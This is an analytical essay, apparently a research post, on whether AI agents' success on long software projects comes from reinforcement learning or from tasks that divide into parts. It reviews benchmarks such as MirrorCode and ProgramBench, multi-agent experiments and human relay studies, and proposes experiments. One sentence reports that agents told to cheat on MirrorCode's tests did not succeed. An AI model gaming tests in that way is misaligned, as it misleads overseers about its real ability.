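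Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the copy has to produce exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. The agent can run the visible tests whenever it wants. On average the benchmark hides another 34%, so an agent that only stores the expected answers will fail. A task counts as solved only if the copy passes every test. Epoch AI scores the copy in an environment that doesn't contain the original, so the agent can't pass by calling it. When the researchers told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded.

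The scaffold is a simple ReAct loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool for running the visible tests. Compaction lets a run continue after the model's context window fills. A single agent has to both design and write the program, because there is no planner to assign work to helpers.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* allowed unusually large budgets. The paper explains that many software benchmarks cap spending at about $1 to $10, even when the task would take a person weeks. Each MirrorCode attempt could use a billion tokens, or more on the largest programs, with no time limit. One attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Those 456 hours are about what a person works in 11 weeks, but the length of a run is weak evidence of ability.

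Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark in June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives solve rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Even failed copies typically passed at least 90% of the tests. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identification codes.

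The reports conflict on whether any model solved the largest programs. According to The Decoder, none did. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper's statement that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. The reports may use different criteria for counting near-perfect copies, or different size groups for pkl. Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run, and another four had a best score above 99%.

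Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses a harder selection of programs. It drops the small ones and tests the other 15 in two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and run for up to seven days, so leaderboard scores aren't comparable with the 56%.

METR staff have described MirrorCode as less representative than METR's main suite. An agent in an ordinary job rarely has a finished copy of the program it is supposed to write.

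### Forty commands in fourteen hours

The best-documented success is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, which are diagrams that show how species are related. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Assuming a 40-hour work week, that is 6 to 49 times as fast as the engineer.

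The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so the task is technically still unsolved. They failed on an unusual case in a command for changing dates, which hardly matters for judging what the agent can do. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages for $100 to $400 each.

If the human estimate is spread evenly over forty commands, each command would take a person 2 to 17 hours. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series. A project of up to four months could therefore consist mostly of pieces that such a model can already do, as the decomposition explanation predicts.

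However, the project's division into commands can't explain the result by itself. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of forty commands would complete all of them about once in a trillion attempts. Either the commands were much easier for the agent than their length suggests, or it found and fixed its failures. The visible tests would have helped it a lot to find and fix failures. The agent also had to design the code that all the commands share for reading and storing trees, and a mistake there could break every command.

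The decomposition explanation fits other MirrorCode programs less well. The features of a configuration language such as pkl affect each other far more than separate commands do, yet Opus 4.7 apparently rebuilt pkl. Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks Python code for problems and formats it. Ruff should be easy to divide, because a code checker consists largely of separate rules. It may have been hard because it is so large and a mistake in any rule is enough to fail the task.

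Lines of code are also a poor guide to difficulty. Clark lists qsv_select at 87,000 lines, more than pkl, although qsv_select only selects and reorders the columns of a table.

### Could the models have remembered the code?

MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen many of them during pretraining. This is called *contamination*, and it could make a copied program look like original engineering.

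Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but wasn't the main reason for them. It expects agents would also do well on an unfamiliar program.

This seems reasonable, but a model that has forgotten every line of gotree might still remember roughly how programs of its kind divide into parts. It would then start with much of the planning done, and a screen for memorised code could easily miss that advantage.

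In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt mentions demonstrations of very large tasks for which the internet contained no results that could have helped the model. This makes memorization a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though even an unpublished task can resemble many published ones.

### A benchmark where every model failed

A month before the full release of MirrorCode, a very similar benchmark seemed to give the opposite result. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and the video software FFmpeg. None of the nine models fully solved any task. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

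The main differences from MirrorCode were the help and the budget the agents had. Unusually large programs can't explain the failures, since the median program has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree. The choice of model can't explain them either, since the same Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode's tasks.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Agent can run the original | Yes | Yes |
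| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Limit per attempt | A billion tokens or more, no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Tasks Opus 4.7 fully solved | 56% | 0% |

ProgramBench and MirrorCode both require an agent to pass every hidden test. Agents often do this on MirrorCode, where a task has hundreds or thousands of tests. The requirement is still severe. The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests, and an agent with a 99.9% chance of passing each one independently would pass them all only 46% of the time.

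Yang and colleagues argue that their time limit didn't hold the models back, because agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of runs. This shows that a longer limit alone would have changed little, but not that the agents had done all they could. GPT 5.4 submitted after a median of only 17 commands and typically wrote nearly all its code in one go. An agent that can't see tests has to notice for itself that its copy is incomplete, whereas in MirrorCode it can see from the failing tests what to do next. Visible tests therefore probably explain much of the gap, and much of the difference in spending, because they give an agent a reason to continue.

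A second possibility is that some ProgramBench tasks are unfair. The AI that wrote the tests could see the source code, but the agent being tested has only the program and its documentation. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no tests that used undocumented commands. But critics pointed to seqtk, a bioinformatics tool whose tests seem to use two undocumented commands. The documentation for FFmpeg is reportedly just a short file that refers the reader to a website, which the agent can't visit. Nobody has shown that a person could get a perfect score on these tasks. The same doubt applies to some extent to MirrorCode, since one programmer who tried its tasks by hand couldn't remember ever passing every test.

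ProgramBench also shows how agents structure a program without help. Yang and colleagues found that the median copy that passed at least 75% of its tests had 3 files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines in the original. The models wrote far fewer functions than human programmers, and most of the functions were longer. This suggests that these models had no strong habit of dividing a large program into modules, a habit we might have expected if RL had made them expert at decomposition. It doesn't prove that the programs were badly designed, since well-organised software can sit in one file.

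Within a week of the zero result, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model had solved one task at each of two settings that let it reason for longer, writing the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other. At the higher setting, it also did significantly better than Opus 4.7 on every measure. The task hadn't changed and the model still couldn't see the tests, so something about the newer model, or the extra reasoning, helped.

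### Many agents on one program

Carlini's C compiler, which the agents got to compile the Linux kernel with the help of GCC, is a much larger project than gotree. The 16 agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Each agent chose the next obvious problem for itself and claimed it by leaving a note in a shared folder. Carlini mostly worked on the tests and the environment around the agents, without which they would have had no good way to choose.

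The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor. On ordinary PCs it needed GCC for a small part of the start-up code, and the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produced with optimisation turned off. Carlini judged the code reasonable but well below an expert's standard. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke existing functions. The agents could divide the remaining jobs between them, but the jobs had become less independent.

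In early experiments, Cursor tried a less structured division of labour, in which agents of equal rank chose their own work from a shared file. The agents avoided difficult jobs and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated planners, which explored the code and created tasks, from workers, which carried them out. Hundreds of these agents ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. The amount of code does not show how good it is, and the browser could display some pages but was far from ready for everyday use.

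Carlini's agents may have managed without planners because they could take their tasks from failing tests. Cursor's agents had to decide which missing browser feature mattered most, even though browsers have public standards and tests, and familiar parts such as reading, arranging and drawing a page. They did this badly until some of them did nothing but plan. The improvement came from reorganising the agents, so it didn't require new training.

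Porting a program to another language leaves less to plan. One example is the port of Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, from Zig to Rust. The old source code already divides the program into files and functions, and the new version should behave the same way, so the old tests still apply.

A port can still be hard when its parts already exist. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tests agents on moving 20 whole projects to a different set of technologies. One task is to port SQLite, which has 358,006 lines of code, to a form that can run in a web browser and similar environments. Each task had 26 runs, and 13 of the 20 tasks were not solved by any model. On seven of those 13, no run reached the final stage of checking.

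Four of the unsolved tasks would have counted as solved if the benchmark had tested only the program's behavior. The benchmark also checks, among other things, whether the agent completed the move to the new technology. A program can behave perfectly while still depending on the old technology, so a claim that a port "passes all the tests" doesn't show that the port is complete.

### Months of progress from two hours of instructions

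Greenblatt's two software runs were more ambitious than most of these projects. He hasn't disclosed the tasks, but he estimates that each would take people 3 to 30 years of labour and that his agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. One run produced a program that beat, or was close to beating, a large closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative.

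Neither run finished its project in the sense that Opus 4.7 finished gotree. Counting only the size of the intended task would credit the agents with years of work they hadn't done. Greenblatt's figure for useful work is more relevant, but it is his own estimate of partial progress, and such an estimate is hard to make from the outside and harder for others to verify.

Before starting, he spent one or two hours writing guidance about what to pursue, which measures to use and what infrastructure to build on. He reused much of it on other tasks. During the runs he reminded the agents of their priorities, told them to keep going and asked them to clean up the code, although the original instructions had covered this. The agents tended to treat the work as finished before attempting any serious improvements.

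The code was low quality. Greenblatt says he has since found methods that would have made most of it acceptable, though not good. He also expects large benefits from 15 minutes of human advice every day or so, because agents often lose sight of the bigger picture in ways obvious even to someone who barely knows the project.

This last observation complicates the comparison with a human relay. A newcomer who knows little about the project could apparently spot mistakes that the agents missed. If so, the agents lacked ordinary judgment more than they lacked months of accumulated context, and dividing the project into smaller pieces would not supply that judgment. But occasional advice from someone with little context is easy to provide, so a project that needs it can still be delegated.

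Greenblatt also used the same setup on an AI research problem where progress was easy and inexpensive to check. The agents made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, compared with at least three months' worth on each software project. They were bad at finding ideas, choosing which to investigate and deciding how long to spend on each. They mostly made small adjustments and waited for experiments to finish.

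This contrast is some of the best evidence that easy checking isn't enough to explain AI success on long tasks. It involves only one task where agents tried to improve a system that other people had already optimised, so there may have been little progress left to make. Still, the gap is at least tenfold, and it is hard to attribute to checking because both kinds of work were easy to check. The software projects probably offered many separate improvements, none of which needed a new idea.

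### What the projects have in common

The table compares the projects by the help the agents had.

| Project | Existing specification | Existing tests | Natural parts | Human guidance | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree in MirrorCode | Original program and its documentation | Yes, many of them visible | More than 40 commands | None during the run | One |
| ProgramBench | Original program and its documentation | Yes, all hidden | Vary by program | None during the run | One |
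| C compiler | The C language and GCC's behaviour | Yes, plus a comparison with GCC | Failing tests, then files of the Linux kernel | Carlini built the tests and the environment | 16 |
| Cursor's browser | Web standards | Public tests exist | Reading, arranging and drawing pages | Cursor chose the goal and the agents' roles | Hundreds |
| Greenblatt's software runs | Comparable existing software | Greenblatt chose the measures | Undisclosed | One to two hours of instructions, then reminders | Many |

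Every project started with a good idea of what the finished program should do. The agents didn't have to find out what users wanted or decide whether the program was worth building. That makes these projects easier to divide than a new product would be, because a stable goal lets separate workers make decisions that fit together.

One agent rebuilt gotree alone, so its success didn't depend on parallel work. But if the 14-hour run outgrew the agent's context window, the agent had to continue from summaries of its earlier work, much as a new agent would when taking over from another, even though no scaffold split up the project.

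### The same programs with older models

Decomposability can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% on MirrorCode and could have managed only simpler programs, such as the calendar utility. The programs would have been just as easy to divide and the tests just as visible, so the newer models' roughly doubled score must be due to differences in the models themselves.

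The improvement may not be due to RL, since a year of progress also brings better pretraining and often larger models. Even if RL caused most of it, we don't know which ability RL improved. A newer model might write each gotree command more accurately, or it might choose a better structure at the start, which would make the pieces easier.

Opus 4.7's scores of 56% and zero show that the conditions of the work matter as well. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposability either, because visible tests both reveal errors and divide a project into smaller tasks. ProgramBench would separate these effects better if one group of agents had a plan that named the parts of the program, another had the visible tests, and a third had both.

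Both explanations therefore seem likely to be partly right about these projects. The older models' failures make it unlikely that any competent model could finish the projects once they were divided into parts, and the same model's failures on ProgramBench and on Greenblatt's research problem make it unlikely that it has a general ability to do months of work. How much of the gain comes from RL is still unknown, because none of the projects compares models that differ only in their RL and work from the same division into parts.

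## How the two effects could be measured separately

Separating the effects of RL and decomposability takes at least four measurements. A model with less RL and a model with more RL would each attempt tasks that are hard to split and tasks that are easy to split. Both kinds of task should take a skilled person working alone the same amount of time and be equally easy to check. Otherwise, a difference in results between the two kinds could come from how long the tasks are or how easily they can be checked.

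### Four horizons and six doublings

Suppose the four measurements gave these 50% horizons, which are invented.

| | Hard to split | Easy to split |
|---|---|---|
| Less RL | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| More RL | 4 hours | 64 hours |

The horizon doubles six times between the lowest figure, 1 hour, and the highest, 64 hours. On the hard-to-split tasks, more RL raises it from 1 hour to 4, which is two doublings. For the model with less RL, switching to easy-to-split tasks also raises it from 1 hour to 4, which is another two. If the effects multiplied, the model with more RL would reach 16 hours on the easy-to-split tasks. It reaches 64, so the remaining two doublings come from the interaction between RL and task splitting.

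The share of the improvement due to RL has no single value, because it depends on which tasks are used to compare the models. RL accounts for two of the six doublings on hard-to-split tasks, but four on easy-to-split tasks, where the horizon goes from 4 hours to 64. Splitting the interaction equally between the two effects would give RL three doublings, but that is a convention, and no experiment could show that it is correct.

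The answer also depends on the unit. In hours, RL alone adds 3, easy splitting alone adds 3, and the other 57 of the 63 hours gained require both. Doublings seem the better unit because horizons have tended to grow by a constant factor.

The interaction can also be negative. If the last figure in the table were 8 hours, the two advantages together would give three doublings instead of the expected four. This could happen if RL and splitting both fix the same weakness, such as a model's tendency to repeat errors it sees in its own history.

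Measuring an interaction takes a lot of data. METR says that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If all four horizons had independent errors of that size, the interaction would be uncertain by about two doublings in either direction, which is as large as the whole interaction in the example. The error should be smaller if both models attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard task then lowers both scores.

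### Deciding which tasks are easy to split

Researchers need to classify tasks by how easily they can be split without looking at how well AIs do on them, preferably before testing any AIs on them. Calling a task easy to split because AI agents do well on it would be circular, and the decomposition explanation would then fit any result.

One way is to build the dependencies into the tasks. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents three coding jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data and a drawing. Each job had 20 subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 were independent of each other. In a mixed version, ten formed a chain and ten were independent. In the most serial version, 16 depended on each other.

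They compared the teams' speed with *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing for how much extra workers can help. With *p* for the share of the work that can run in parallel and *s* for the number of workers, the law is:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times as fast if 50% can, and 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. The teams' speed-ups were larger on jobs with more parallel work, but fell short of the limit on the most parallel jobs, mainly with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

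The experiment measured speed, which isn't enough to draw conclusions about horizons, because a chain of subtasks that can't run in parallel may still pass easily from one worker to the next. The method is still useful because Mieczkowski and colleagues knew how divisible each version was without seeing any AI results.

For existing software, researchers could ask engineers to rate in advance how decomposable the projects are, or count how often a past change to one file forced changes in others. The most direct measure is a human relay, in which people take turns working on a task for four hours each. Suppose two tasks each take one person 40 hours, but a relay needs 60 hours of total labour to finish one and 200 to finish the other. The ratios of relay labour to solo labour, 1.5 and 5, measure how decomposable the tasks are without depending on AI.

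### The one relay experiment

Very few people have tried this. The best-known attempt is by Ought, a research organisation that studied whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them into self-contained parts. From September to November 2018, it had programmers work in relay on mathematical programming puzzles from Project Euler. Each programmer had ten minutes, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and started without having seen any of the earlier work.

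Ought recruited 103 volunteers, who started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. One volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The total labour was too small to show that the problems don't divide into ten-minute stints. Forty-eight hours make 288 stints, or about seven per problem, so the average problem received 72 minutes of work. That is about what one person would need without handoffs, and far below the cap of 100 times the normal labour that Greenblatt suggested. Only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people. Ought had no comparison group of people working alone, and it pointed out that relay players might improve with practice.

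The individual chains are more informative than the total. In the longest, 41 players worked for a combined total of almost seven hours and made substantial progress but never found a one-line bug. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which was difficult in ten minutes. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed his whole turn to read it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

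In 2019 Ought moved on to software that arranged the subtasks in a tree, so that each person saw only one part. Nobody seems to have published results from a relay with stints of a day or a week on a large software project, the comparison needed to measure the decomposed horizon. The guess that the 2026 projects have a decomposed horizon of a few days therefore remains untested.

### The same model before and after RL

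Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training. Some companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. If such a company also releases a checkpoint from before RL, outsiders can give both versions the same tasks. The two versions have the same size and pretraining, so this test avoids the main difficulty in comparing this year's models with last year's on MirrorCode.

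The comparison measures the effect of one course of RL, and it can easily give RL too much credit. A model straight from pretraining may fail every task because it can't call tools. RL would then get credit for teaching a format that a few worked examples could have taught. A fairer comparison would start from a checkpoint that can already act as an agent and test several later checkpoints as RL continues.

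If nearly all the training tasks were software jobs that divide into tested pieces, RL may help more on tasks that divide well only because the model practised on them. A developer could check this by training two copies from the same checkpoint, one on tasks that divide well and one on tasks that don't, then testing each copy on both kinds.

Motwani and colleagues' experiment with chained word problems is a small version of this design. Researchers outside the leading companies can't apply it to those companies' best models, because the companies don't release the earlier checkpoints.

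### The same model with and without helpers

The opposite approach is to keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes such an experiment on long coding tasks. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code each attempted every task with and without the ability to start helper agents. The model, prompt, environment and time limit stayed the same.

This design measures the value of having helpers, not the value of the task being divisible. An agent without helpers can still write a list of jobs and do them one after another. If switching the helpers off made no difference, the task might not be divisible, or the agent might have already divided it by itself.

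A scaffold may also divide the work badly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included six frameworks for dividing work automatically. On one task with a lot of context, all six failed, but a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Someone who tested only the automatic frameworks would have wrongly concluded that the task was hard to split.

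Adding helpers usually also adds computing. Ten helpers can use ten hours of model time in one hour, so an equal time limit doesn't ensure equal computing. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) accounts for this by tracking cost along with score. It studies one type of team, a lead agent with workers, on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

Whether single agents or teams score higher can depend on how researchers equalise the computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts, and the single agents did at least as well. In *PACE* (2026), teams that debated the answer scored 7.7 points higher than single agents with 100 thinking tokens, but that budget was so small that it cut off the reasoning. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the teams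 scored 2.3 to 3.5 points lower.

Dividing a task can still help an unchanged model make use of a large computing budget. *WybeCoder* (2026), which is about writing code with verified correctness, tested how long to continue one run of GPT-5 before starting an independent second run. Continuing one run was the better use of computing up to about 1,200 model calls with a system that breaks the problem into subgoals, compared with about 22 for sequential agents. Dividing the problem therefore let the same model use about 55 times as many calls effectively in a single run. This doesn't mean the horizon grew 55-fold, because more calls don't solve proportionally longer tasks.

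### Teams on divisible and sequential tasks

A scaffold experiment is more useful when it includes tasks of both kinds. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, compared single agents with four types of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents. Members of a decentralised team debate each other, while members of an independent team never communicate. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct contact between members.

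The table gives results from the revised version of the study, which covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
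| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

When a centralised team answered a question about a merger, one agent looked at regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent needed only three steps to make a wall: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the item. A multi-agent team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that every agent could already see.

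The contrast fits the idea that decomposability matters, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways. The study's most robust statistical finding is that teams help less when a single agent already scores above about 45%, and Finance Agent starts below that level while PlanCraft starts above it. A low starting score can't fully explain Finance Agent's gain, because teams gained little on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, which start slightly lower.

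Extra work may explain part of the teams' gain on Finance Agent. Kim and colleagues report that they gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets, but their appendix lists a limit of 10 iterations for a single agent and a combined limit of 45 for the three helpers in a centralised team. Centralised teams also averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents. The PlanCraft result is more convincing, because extra work can't explain why the teams did so badly there.

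The study's measure of task structure doesn't solve the circularity problem. Kim and colleagues give each benchmark a "domain complexity" score, but one of its three components is the observed drop in performance from using teams, and they calibrated the final score against the results. Even so, Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) have nearly the same score. They attribute the contrast between these benchmarks to decomposability based on how the tasks work, which seems reasonable but is only a judgment about two benchmarks.

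Their experiment also doesn't measure the effect of RL, because they never trained the models or compared versions with different amounts of RL training. The tasks are also much shorter than a month of programming. A typical Finance Agent question takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes.

A follow-up test on three newer models hints that teams help a model less when it is more capable on its own. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash scored 36% and 34%. With their best teams, all three scored between 48% and 50%, so the two weaker models gained much more. The models come from two companies and differ in many ways, so we can't attribute this pattern to their RL.

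### Forcing an agent to start afresh

Another design interrupts a single agent at fixed intervals, erases its context and makes it continue from notes. If the agent does as well as it does without interruptions, the task didn't require it to remember anything that the notes left out. If it does worse, the difference measures how much the handoffs reduce its performance.

Anchan and Sen built a mathematical model of this trade-off. An agent that keeps its whole history makes more errors as the text builds up, while a fresh agent avoids this problem but loses some information at the handoff. In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Its error rate is about 1% at first, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. A handoff ruins the task about 2% of the time.

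The table gives the chance of finishing without an error under these assumptions. In the last column, handoffs ruin the task more often, 18% of the time.

| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every 5 | New agent every 5, costly handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 41% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 0.5% |

With cheap handoffs, fresh agents are already ahead at 20 transactions. With costly ones, they are behind at 20 and ahead at 50.

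Anchan and Sen then tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how errors grew in single-agent runs. To find how much a handoff hurt performance, they compared runs in which the same agent continued with paired runs in which a new agent took over. From these measurements they predicted that a series of new agents, each taking five steps, would start to beat a single agent when the task was 10 steps long. The new agents did win at all three lengths tested, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and their success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions. This match is impressive, but it comes from one task and one model, and no run was short enough to test whether the advantage begins at 10 steps.

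Nobody seems to have used this design to study RL, though it is well suited to this. Researchers could measure both quantities for the same model before and after training. If RL slows the growth of errors in a long history, the model should improve even on tasks that can't be divided. If RL mainly makes handoffs easier, the improvement should be largest on tasks that a model can continue from notes.

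The main risk is that an agent fails after a reset because it wrote a poor summary, even though a good one would have been enough. Anchan and Sen measured handoffs with notes of three different lengths, and a careful study would also try notes written by a stronger model or a person. Resets can also help by removing old errors from the agent's context, so a small total effect could be the sum of a large benefit and a similarly large harm.

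### Success on the whole and on the parts

Researchers can also give an agent each part of a project separately and compare the results with its success on the whole. Suppose a project has ten parts and the agent completes each one 90% of the time. If nothing else could go wrong, it would complete the whole project about 35% of the time. A lower success rate means that the agent also has trouble planning, connecting the parts or keeping track of the work, while a higher rate means that it repairs some of its failures.

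The comparison is most useful with two checkpoints. In this invented example, RL raises success on the whole project from 10% to 60%.

| | Success on each part | Whole project, predicted from the parts | Whole project, observed | Observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 90% | 35% | 10% | 0.29 |
| After RL | 97% | 74% | 60% | 0.81 |

Better work on the parts multiplies success by 2.1, and better handling of everything between the parts multiplies it by 2.8, which together give the sixfold gain. We would expect the second factor if RL teaches models to manage long tasks, but the first could be large even if RL didn't teach them to do so.

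Whoever defined the parts has already done much of the planning, so the agent's success on them partly reflects that person's work. The calculation also assumes that failures on different parts are independent. If the agent fails all the parts of some projects and none of the parts of others, it will complete more whole projects than the calculation predicts, even if it corrects none of its mistakes. Some tasks have no parts to test, and the two explanations disagree most about those tasks.

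### Adding team time to the horizon

METR's curve uses only solo time to predict success. A researcher could add team time:

log-odds of success = a − b × log(solo time) − c × log(team time)

Here *a* reflects the agent's general ability, while *b* and *c* measure how much its success falls as each kind of time increases. Suppose two tasks would each take one person 40 hours, but a good team could finish the first in 5 hours and the second in 35. If an agent does equally well on both, *c* is zero and only the total amount of work matters. If it does much better on the first, *c* is positive. Fitting the formula to checkpoints with different amounts of RL would show whether training changes *b*, *c* or only *a*.

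Current data couldn't support this regression. Solo and team times are very similar for tasks as short as METR's, so the regression could barely separate their effects. Nobody has measured team times for METR's suite, and its solo times are noisy. If team times were estimated more accurately than solo times, the regression could wrongly attribute part of solo time's effect to team time.

METR's data are unlikely to support an extra term, which would mean estimating two slopes per model. METR's own tests suggest that the data can't reliably determine even one. METR compared several versions of its curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The version with one slope shared by all models predicted best, ahead of a version that estimated a separate slope for each model.

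The labour needed in a relay would be a better second variable, because jobs like the fifty database conversions suit a relay but a team would hardly speed them up. But the data would cost more to collect.

### Why comparing domains isn't enough

Different fields might serve as natural experiments, though perhaps not reliable ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance system to estimate time horizons outside METR's main suite. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes in early 2025 and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer work were much shorter but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

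The horizon on one set of contest mathematics problems doubled about every three months, even though such problems are hard to hand over halfway through. Their answers are easy to check, so this growth may favour the training explanation. The evidence is limited, however, because these horizons partly measure difficulty rather than length. METR defines the length of a contest problem as the total time people would spend on it, one after another, until somebody succeeds, so a 20-minute problem that one person in ten can solve counts as about 200 minutes.

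In computer use, the short horizons may have little to do with RL on long tasks or with decomposability. OSWorld, a benchmark paper, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined. An agent that misses a button can fail a two-minute task no matter how well the task divides into subtasks.

The fields also differ in how much RL developers applied to them, how easily a program can check the answers and how well the human times are known. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with RL. Its comparison therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, and METR didn't match the fields for decomposability. For several benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. The comparison is good evidence that horizons have grown quickly in several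 fields, but we can't use it to determine why.

### The most informative feasible experiment

The best affordable test would combine checkpoints, specially built tasks and forced resets. It would compare an open-weight model that can already use tools but has had little RL with one or two later checkpoints from the same RL run. The starting model should have a short time horizon, perhaps an hour or two, so that the available tasks are long enough to measure its improvement.

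Each task would have two versions, one easy to split into parts and one hard to split. For instance, both versions of a payroll program might contain 20 rules for tax, overtime and pensions. In the easy-to-split version, each rule would use only the employee's record. In the hard-to-split version, the rules would use each other's results, so a programmer would have to work out a consistent order and rounding method for all of them. Researchers would time people working alone on each version and adjust the versions until the times matched.

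Ease of checking is harder to match between the two versions, because a failing test for an independent rule also shows the agent what to work on next. One solution is to return only one score for the whole program. The agent could then check its progress equally often on both versions, but the tests wouldn't divide the project for it.

This would cost much less than timing people on month-long projects. Suppose the researchers built six pairs of tasks at each of six lengths: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. Timing one person on each of the 72 tasks would take 756 hours. To confirm which versions divide well, they could also run relays with two-hour stints on the tasks of eight hours or more, stopping each relay at three times the solo time. That would take at most 2,016 hours. At $50 an hour, human labour would cost up to about $140,000 in total. A single timing per task is noisy, so any extra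 money would be best spent on repeating the timings.

Each checkpoint would attempt every task both with its full history and with forced resets, under the same budget. The table gives the full-history horizons that pure versions of the explanations predict, starting from a horizon of one hour.

| What explains the gains | Hard to split, less RL | Hard to split, more RL | Easy to split, less RL | Easy to split, more RL |
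|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 1 hour | 8 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Decomposability alone | 1 hour | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Interaction alone | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 8 hours |

The resets would help show which skill had changed. If RL taught the model to use a long history, resets should undo much of the gain from RL on both kinds of task. If decomposability explains the gain, resets should do little harm on the easy-to-split tasks, even for the checkpoint with less RL. If the gain depends on both, because RL taught the model to plan and write notes, resets on those tasks should do little harm to the checkpoint with more RL but more harm to the one with less.

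Real results would probably be mixed, and the most important measurement would be the horizon on hard-to-split tasks after RL. Decomposition could not easily explain a large increase there, since those tasks don't divide into easy pieces. No increase would be strong evidence against the training explanation for that model, but weaker evidence against it for the leading models, which may have trained on much longer rollouts. The companies that built the leading models could settle that question by running the same tasks on their own checkpoints.

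## Tasks that resist delegation

The payroll program whose rules use each other's results is an artificial example of a *delegation-resistant task*, one that gets done much worse or much more slowly when workers with limited context pass it between them. Ordinary work can be hard to hand over for at least five reasons, some of which matter much less for an AI than for a person.

### What makes a task hard to pass on

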